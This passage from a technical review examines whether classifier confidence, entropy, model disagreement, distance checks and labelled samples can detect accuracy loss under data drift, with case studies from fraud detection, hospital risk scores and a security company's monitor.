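PRODEM's estimates had the right direction but not always the right size. False positives rose by 201% for transactions over the six months, against an estimate of 170%, and by 173% for accounts, against an estimate of 144%. The share of fraud value detected fell by 55.6% for transactions, against an estimate of 34.1%, and by 32.4% for accounts, against an estimate of 51.3%. Sethi and colleagues call these estimates remarkably accurate, which overstates their accuracy for the share of fraud value detected.

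The test also gave PRODEM labels that a live system would not have had in time. Sethi and colleagues say fraud labels take one to six months to arrive, but the network was trained on the third month's labels and used from the fourth month. With a six-month delay, those labels would have been complete only when the test ended. Sethi and colleagues' formula for the share of fraud detected also divides by the total value of real frauds, which nobody knows until the labels arrive.

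The comparison with confidence is also weak. The classifier was trained with extra weight on the rare frauds, which tends to make its fraud probabilities too high. PRODEM learned from a month of labels, while the confidence rule used a fixed cut-off. A fairer comparison would have used the same month of labels to calibrate the scores and then estimated the confusion matrix with CBPE, but Sethi and colleagues did not include one.

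The figures for the two simple rules are also hard to reconcile. With two classes, an entropy above 0.8 bits is the same as a confidence below about 0.76, so the entropy rule should flag everything that the confidence rule flags, plus predictions with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.76. But according to the published percentages, for every 100 errors on transactions, the confidence rule wrongly flagged 49 correct predictions and the entropy rule only 46. Rounding can explain this only if practically all the extra predictions were wrong. One of the rules probably worked differently from its description.

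The classifier got worse on both datasets, so the test can't show how often PRODEM, or a confidence alarm, would go off in a period when nothing was wrong.

### Risk scores that rank patients well but overstate the risk

Hospital data have fewer gaps of this kind because hospitals do not turn away the patients with the highest scores. Researchers have followed some medical risk models for a decade, and they have often found that a model's probabilities become wrong while it still ranks patients well.

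An early example is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), which built seven models from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but increasingly overstated the risk. The overstatement grew for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions over the period, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023).

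Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over ten years of operations in Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients as care improved, which would raise the predictions without raising the number of deaths.

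Overstating the risk of a rare outcome makes a classifier underconfident, as with the advertisements that few people click on. If EuroSCORE had been used as a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, and no patient's predicted risk had exceeded 50%, its average confidence would have fallen from 94.4% to 92.4%. Its accuracy would have risen from 95.9% to 97.2%, so the fall in confidence would have given an operator a false alarm.

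### Five years of a national risk score

Average confidence can also stay the same when the outcomes change. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. It is a logistic regression fitted to data from 2016. Kolla and colleagues took one score per patient each December, for more than 5 million patients a year, and compared it with what had happened by March. They counted the tenth of patients with the highest scores as flagged:

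| Scores from December | Mean predicted risk | Actual rate | Accuracy | Flagged patients who had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 89.9% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 89.9% | 14.3% |

The scores from December 2018 and December 2019 had the same mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range, to the reported precision, but the outcomes that followed were very different. The COVID-19 pandemic, which reached the United States in early 2020, may explain part of the change, but the patients' records from December 2019 could not have contained any sign of it.

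With a threshold of 0.5, and ignoring the few patients with a risk above 50%, average confidence would have been 96.1% in both years, while accuracy would have risen from 96.1% to 96.9%. This 0.8-point error is large compared with the share of patients who had the outcome. Adding up the predicted risks for December 2019, as CBPE does, gives about 218,000 admissions or deaths. The actual number was about 175,000, so the estimate was about a quarter too high.

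At the threshold that Kolla and colleagues used, precision (the share of flagged patients who had the outcome) fell by four percentage points between 2016 and 2020, but accuracy was the same. The model made more false alarms, but this was offset by fewer missed cases, because there were fewer cases to miss. Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not have revealed the drop in precision. An operator who cares about wasted interventions therefore needs an estimate of precision, and the chest X-ray tests showed that precision is much harder to estimate from confidence than accuracy is.

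### When calibration goes first

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. None of them changed during that time. The three figures in each of the middle columns are for the validation before deployment, the first six months of use and the period after that:

| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Delay of labels |
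|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: support for diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: adverse outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

The calibration slope is the number you multiply the predicted log-odds by to match the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, predictions made with 95% confidence are right only 89% of the time, so average confidence would be too high.

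Kopanitsa also found that the systems overstated risk overall, which makes predictions of "no event" underconfident. The two errors push average confidence in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which was larger.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than ranking. This is convincing for systems A and B, whose AUC barely changed in the first six months. It is less clear for system D, whose AUC had already fallen by 0.03 while its calibration slope was still within the margin of error of 1. The ranking of patients eventually worsened too, with the AUC of A, B and D each falling by between 0.04 and 0.07.

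*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. It found that a model overpredicted deaths in the last fifth of the data, although its calibration slope stayed close to 1 and it still ranked patients well. The study calls this kind of error "level drift", and it can be corrected simply by changing the model's baseline risk. But the operator needs recent outcomes to know how much to change the baseline.

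In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues tested how much such repairs achieve. They trained random forests on veterans' operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tracked the models' performance to 2023. Both accuracy and calibration got worse. The readmission model changed most, as readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations. Its threshold was a predicted risk of 8.8%, so overstating risk even slightly could push many patients over it.

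Davis and colleagues then let a drift detector trigger recalibration whenever known outcomes showed that calibration had worsened. Six recalibrations in ten years restored the readmission model's accuracy. The models for death and pneumonia also regained stable calibration, but not their original accuracy. An operator could therefore have trusted the probabilities from those two models even though the models were still less accurate than before.

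### An entropy monitor at a security company

None of these hospital studies used confidence as an alarm. The security company WithSecure did, according to *Machine Learning in a Changing World* by van Heeswijk, one of its data scientists. The company's classifier uses the programs, domains and file types on a computer to classify it as a server, a technical user's computer or a non-technical user's computer.

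The monitor calculates the entropy of each prediction and averages it over all computers assigned to the same class. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.32 bits, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 have 1.53 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

To check the monitor, Van Heeswijk compared each class's average entropy with its recall on labelled data, for several versions of the classifier. Entropy tended to rise when recall fell. Around the turn of the year, recall dropped suddenly for every version, and entropy peaked at the same time. Van Heeswijk concludes that entropy was a good indicator of performance in this case, but says other cases may differ.

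The account gives no correlation, error rates or count of missed or false alarms, and the turn of the year is a single event. It was probably easy to detect. People use their computers differently during holidays, so the inputs likely changed, and nobody was trying to disguise a server as a laptop.

Averaging by predicted class also fits recall poorly, because recall is measured over the computers that truly belong to a class. If the classifier mistakes servers for technical users' machines, recall falls for servers, but the uncertain predictions raise the average uncertainty for technical users. When scores are calibrated, average confidence within a predicted class estimates precision.

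Van Heeswijk also reports several months in which the inputs changed noticeably while accuracy and recall stayed high. A monitor that tracked changes in the inputs would have raised a false alarm.

### Failures that nobody reports

Well-documented incidents involving a confidence monitor are hard to find. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was out of use for a time after its alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, but the warning sign was the number of alerts, not the model's confidence. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a fall in precision from 0.78 to below 0.70 that no monitor reliably detected, but the fall was simulated. The veterans' risk score is the closest to a real case, though we can only infer from the published scores that a confidence monitor would have raised no alarm.

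Such failures could be more common than this scarcity suggests, because few operators publish anything, and those who do usually have a success to report. Mastercard's researchers presented a new monitor, WithSecure described a method that worked, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports higher revenue from a new way of training Meta's nonpayment detectors when labels come late. A company whose monitor raised no alert during a costly failure has little reason to write about it, and may not even know about the failure if the frauds went unreported.

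### Decisions that change the labels

Even an operator who publishes everything can compare confidence only with the outcomes that its own decisions allowed it to observe. In the transaction data for PRODEM, the card issuer had declined about half of all transactions. Nobody knows how many of those were fraudulent, so the results cover only the transactions that the issuer approved.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that a useful hospital model can make its own predictions look wrong. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, and that 200 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Because of the score, doctors give all of them extra care, which prevents 50 of the 200 from deteriorating. The recorded rate is then 15%, so the model appears to overstate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates the score to 15% and gives extra care only to patients above 18%, the next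 1,000 similar patients get none, and 200 of them deteriorate.

Extra care for flagged patients could in principle explain part of the change in the veterans' risk score, which went into use in January 2019, just before its predictions became too high. But if that care had been the main cause, the outcome should have fallen most among flagged patients. Between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, it fell by about 15% among them and by about 24% among everyone else.

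## Confidence compared with other signals and with a labelled sample

When a classifier makes mistakes with high confidence, an operator needs more than its scores to find them. Other models and the inputs themselves can provide some of the missing information without labels, but each helps only with certain kinds of change in the data. Labels for a random sample of new cases help with any kind of change, if the operator can get them in time.

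### Disagreement between models

If a second model disagrees with the classifier about a case, at least one of them is wrong, however confident the classifier is. The check fails when both make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, therefore pushed a group of check models to differ from the classifier:

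1. Train several check models on the classifier's training data.
2. Count a new case as misclassified if the majority of the check models disagrees with the classifier.
3. Retrain the check models, giving a small weight to the majority's answers on those cases. The models then keep disagreeing with the classifier there and may find more of its errors.
4. After five rounds, use the share of cases not counted as misclassified as the estimated accuracy.

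Their proof requires the check models to be right almost everywhere that the classifier is right, and to be either right or divided where it is wrong. In one version, the check models differed only in their random starting values. In another, training also adapted them to the unlabelled new inputs. The average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Data | Average confidence | Check models, random starts | Check models, adapted |
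|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another source | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Corrupted photographs | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife photographs | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Product reviews | 29.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

These are large improvements, but average confidence did unusually badly here. On the census records it was off by only about one point, which left little room for improvement. The adapted check model was also only slightly better than low confidence at finding individual errors in the product reviews (F1 of 0.43 against 0.42).

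### D3M and hospital records

Retraining a group of models for every batch is expensive. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid it with a network whose last layer produces a distribution of raw scores for each case instead of a single set. Their monitor, D3M, works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 batches of reference cases, ignoring the labels.
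2. For each batch, generate 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. To do this, draw raw scores at random, convert them to probabilities and draw a class for each case from those probabilities.
3. Find the set that differs most from the classifier's predictions, and record the share of cases on which it differs.
4. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its share is higher than in 90% of the reference batches.

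This disagreement procedure closely resembles a confidence check because the classifier's own probabilities are averages over the same random scores. At the standard sampling temperature, which Nguyen and colleagues used in all but one of their tests, the probability that an alternative prediction differs from the classifier's is therefore one minus the classifier's confidence. In the five-level loan example, the alternatives would differ on an average of 12.4% of the reference loans and 17.3% of the later ones, which is 100% minus the average confidence in each period. Taking the maximum of 5,000 sets raises both figures but adds no information.

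Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other alarms on three changes known to lower accuracy. The table shows how often each alarm went off for batches of 50 cases:

| Signal | Heart patients at other hospitals | New everyday photographs | Tissue images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Change in the entropy of several networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
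| Distance from the training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Second classifier that separates old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron (models retrained to disagree) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron did better than the entropy alarm on all three changes, so deliberate disagreement seems to provide information that uncertainty alone does not. D3M's advantage over entropy is less certain. Its detection rate for heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs, and the averages include only runs with few false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the changes, which an operator cannot do before a change happens. With batches of 200, D3M detected all three changes at least 99% of the time.

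In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues took a network trained on hospital admissions up to mid-2017 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and followed it in half-year steps to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. On the project's website, they identify the records as the GEMINI hospital dataset and report that distance-based alarms went off often over the same period. An operator who relied on those alarms would have investigated many harmless changes.

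That test shows that D3M can avoid false alarms, but it contains no real loss of performance to detect. To create one, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on patients aged 18 to 52 and replaced some of the test patients with people over 85. Every method detected the change. It was very large, since 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group.

### Distance from the training data

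An input's distance from the training data can reveal some errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. The loan classifier described earlier was 99.8% confident about a borrower whose debt ratio was far outside its training range, and checking that range would have flagged the loan. For images, distance can be measured between embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a network computes so that similar pictures are close together. An operator can combine distance with average thresholded confidence (ATC) by also counting a prediction as wrong if its input is further from the training data than 99% of reference cases. This can only lower ATC's accuracy estimate, so it helps when the estimate is too high but makes it worse when the classifier is accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

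Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used distance alone. They kept a prediction only if enough training images lay close to the image being classified, and varied the distance limit to keep between 10% and 100% of the images. Their results imply that, averaged over that range, one classifier's accuracy rose from 70% to about 83% on newly collected photographs. On ObjectNet, a much harder collection, it rose from 27% to about 43%, so most of the predictions they kept were still wrong.

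They compared the classifier's own confidence with distance at telling images in the new collections from ordinary ones. They did not test whether confidence would have picked out errors equally well, which is a different task because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image. One rival method worked best at settings that reduce it to plain confidence. For one network, its AUROC was 0.62 on the newly collected photographs and 0.89 on ObjectNet, compared with 0.59 and 0.85 for distance.

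A distance check also fails when new cases resemble old ones. The applications for the loans with low first-year payments looked like those of the safest borrowers, so these loans would have passed a distance check as easily as a confidence check.

### An outside model as a reference

A model trained on much broader data may recognise inputs that the classifier does not. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP or SigLIP, two models trained to match images with text, as such a reference. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

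1. Measure how well each new image matches the name of each class, according to the outside model.
2. Convert the matches to probabilities, with a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the classifier's probabilities over the whole batch.
3. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and add up the products. Set a threshold on this score with reference data, as in ATC, and use the share of new images below it as the estimated error rate.

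For example, suppose the classifier gives each of two images a 90% probability of showing a cat rather than a dog. The outside model gives the first an 80% probability of being a cat and the second 20%. The scores are then 0.78 and 0.56, so FRAP can treat the second prediction as wrong even though the classifier was equally confident about both.

Across 18 sets of images, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 12.3 for average confidence, 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT, a method that compares the distribution of the classifier's probabilities with that of the old labels. However, FRAP was the most accurate method on only six sets. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while average confidence was off by 2.0. On satellite photographs from the collection that the suitability filter used, FRAP's error was 3.4 points, compared with 4.0 for average confidence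 and 2.6 for ATC.

The outside model also contributed less than these averages suggest. When Li and colleagues replaced it with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1 points, so almost three quarters of the improvement over average confidence did not depend on the outside model. That part probably came from the threshold that FRAP shares with ATC.

### When the inputs do not change

None of these signals can detect concept shift when the mix of inputs stays the same, because the check models learned the old relation between inputs and labels, distances from the training data do not change, and CLIP gives the same output for the same picture. The proof that D3M's kind of disagreement indicates a loss of accuracy explicitly assumes that the true labelling rule is the same in both periods. Li and colleagues also restrict their problem to covariate shift.

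A newer outside model might reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because it may have been trained on labels that reflect the new relation. The impossibility result described earlier does not rule this out, since it applies to an analyst who knows only the old data and the new inputs. For example, when laboratories changed their formula for kidney function, a model trained on results from the new formula could have classified the same patients differently than the old classifier did.

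FRAP would not detect this even with a newer model, because it sets its threshold on the old reference cases, and the newer model disagrees with the classifier about those as well. If the inputs have the same mix in both periods, the scores do too, and the estimated error rate does not change. The operator would have to compare the classifier with the newer model directly, which is less precise. When Li and colleagues treated the outside model's predictions as the true labels, the average error was 10.3 points for CLIP and 9.2 for SigLIP. A newer credit model also needs recent loan outcomes, which its builder would have to wait for.

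### How many labels are enough

A random sample of new cases with correct labels gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy after any kind of shift. If the accuracy is *p* and the operator labels *n* cases, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the estimate. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²,

where *e* is the desired half-width. At an accuracy of 85%, about 196 labels give an interval of plus or minus 5 points, about 544 give 3 points and about 4,900 give 1 point. These numbers are for very large batches. In a batch of 10,000 cases, the first two are only slightly lower, but the third falls to about 3,300.

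Even the smallest of these samples can reveal a drop in accuracy that every confidence method misses. In the five-level example where borrowers with good records started to lose their jobs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 78.6% while average confidence did not change. With a random sample of 196 labelled cases, the interval for accuracy would lie entirely below 87.6% about nine times out of ten.

When the change is small, average confidence can estimate accuracy better than a few hundred labels can. On batches of 2,000 census records, it was typically off by about one percentage point, and an operator would need about 700 random labels from each batch to do as well with labels alone. However, the operator can calculate the margin of error for a random sample but does not know the bias of average confidence.

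Rare classes need larger samples. In the earlier fraud example, 1.0% of the transactions that the classifier cleared were fraudulent before the criminals changed their methods, and 2.4% afterwards. A sample of 196 cleared transactions would contain about two frauds before the change and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 and 24, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

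### Labels for confident predictions

Operators often label the cases with the lowest confidence, as in the AURORA malware test. These labels help with correcting mistakes and retraining, but they contain no information about errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

In the example with the job losses, the accuracy of predictions made with 0.95 confidence falls from 95% to 80%, and nothing else changes. An operator who labels only loans with confidence below 0.7 will find that 61% of those predictions are right, as their confidence implies. Labelling more of these loans would only make the operator more certain that nothing is wrong.

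The solution is to sample from both groups and weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose there are 10,000 loans, and the operator labels 100 with a confidence of at least 0.8 and 100 with a lower confidence:

| Confidence | Loans | Labelled | Right | Accuracy implied by confidence | Estimated right in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 8,000 | 100 | 81 | 92.5% | 6,480 |
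| Below 0.8 | 2,000 | 100 | 68 | 68.0% | 1,360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 149 | 87.6% | 7,840 |

Each labelled loan in the first group stands for 80 loans, and each one in the second stands for 20. The estimated accuracy is 78.4%, close to the true 78.6%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 149/200, or 74.5%, because uncertain cases make up a larger share of the sample than of all the loans. The table also shows that the problem is in the confident predictions, which are right 81% of the time instead of 92.5%.

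Splitting the labels equally makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise here. The interval is plus or minus 6.4 points, compared with 5.7 for 200 loans chosen at random. Labelling 160 confident predictions and 40 uncertain ones would also give about 5.7. An equal split makes sense if the operator also wants to find errors or retrain the classifier, as long as the high-confidence group gets enough labels.

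The unlabelled cases can also help estimate accuracy. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a model's predictions with labels collected at different rates, 20% and 30% in an example with wines. A simple version estimates accuracy as the average confidence over all cases minus the average overconfidence in a random labelled sample. If the scores in the five-level example are calibrated, this gives the same precision with about 11% fewer labels. After the job losses, it requires just as many labels, but the estimate is still unbiased.

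### Requesting labels as the data drift

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, estimate accuracy without labels while the data change gradually, and request labels only when the estimate becomes too uncertain. They assume that the probabilities of being positive for a case in one period and a case in the next differ by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the cases, so similar cases have similar probabilities.

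The distance between two identical cases is zero, so they must have the same probability in consecutive periods. This rules out the job losses in the loan example. The relation between inputs and labels can still reverse over many periods if one class gradually moves away from a region and another moves in.

The method, called IUPM, works as follows:

1. Link the cases of each period to those of the period before, so that the total distance across all links is as small as possible. This is a standard problem known as optimal transport, and it allows one case to have links to several others.
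2. Follow the links back to the labelled reference cases. If 70% of a new case's links, by weight, lead to positive cases, give it a 70% probability of being positive.
3. Use these probabilities to calculate the chance *q* that each prediction is right. The average is the estimated accuracy.
4. Measure the uncertainty of each case as √(*q*(1 − *q*)). If the average exceeds 0.1, request labels for the half of the batch with the highest uncertainty, and use them in later links.

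The limit of 0.1 is strict, since the average is 0.0995 even if every prediction has a 99% chance of being right. Koebler and colleagues prove that the error of the label-free estimate is at most *L* times the distance the inputs moved, summed over all periods. The possible error therefore grows over time, so the method needs occasional labels.

They tested it on simulated points and on images that they altered step by step. These were the average errors in percentage points:

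| Data | Average confidence | ATC | IUPM, no new labels | IUPM with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rotating crescents of points | 35.3 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Two rotating clusters of points | 44.0 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| Rotating handwritten digits | 49.3 | 48.4 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, average of seven alterations | 9.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The first two rows are for a small neural network. Rotation suits this method because it moves the data in small steps while changing the correct label for a given position. A classifier that keeps its old boundary can then be confidently wrong about most points. On the photographs, where the alterations mainly made the task harder, IUPM beat ATC by only about one point, and ATC was better on rotated photographs.

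Choosing uncertain cases to label reduced the number of labels needed. On the crescents, IUPM made 10 requests in 100 steps, or 5% of all cases, while choosing cases at random took 22 or 23 requests to keep the uncertainty equally low. Both approaches had about the same error. Koebler and colleagues did not compare either approach with the simplest use of the labels, estimating accuracy directly from a random sample.

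Koebler and colleagues also tested a network trained on school portraits from 1930 to 1934. It remained about equally accurate until 1966, then did much worse, and partly recovered by 1996. None of the confidence methods tracked the drop, but IUPM did, although it needed new labels to track the recovery. Koebler and colleagues point out that the hair of male students around 1980 resembled that of female students around 1930, so the network probably relied on a feature whose meaning had changed. The test used a real change over time, but it covers only one network and one long episode.

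An operator can't confirm the smoothness assumption without labels from the new period. Koebler and colleagues estimate a minimum value for *L* by finding the closest pair of cases with different labels in consecutive periods, which requires labels for both cases. If the assumption fails suddenly, as with the job losses, the links still lead to the old outcomes and the estimated accuracy does not fall. If the method selects cases for labelling, it selects those with conflicting links, which may not be those whose outcomes have changed. An operator who can obtain labels quickly could protect against this by choosing some of the cases at random.
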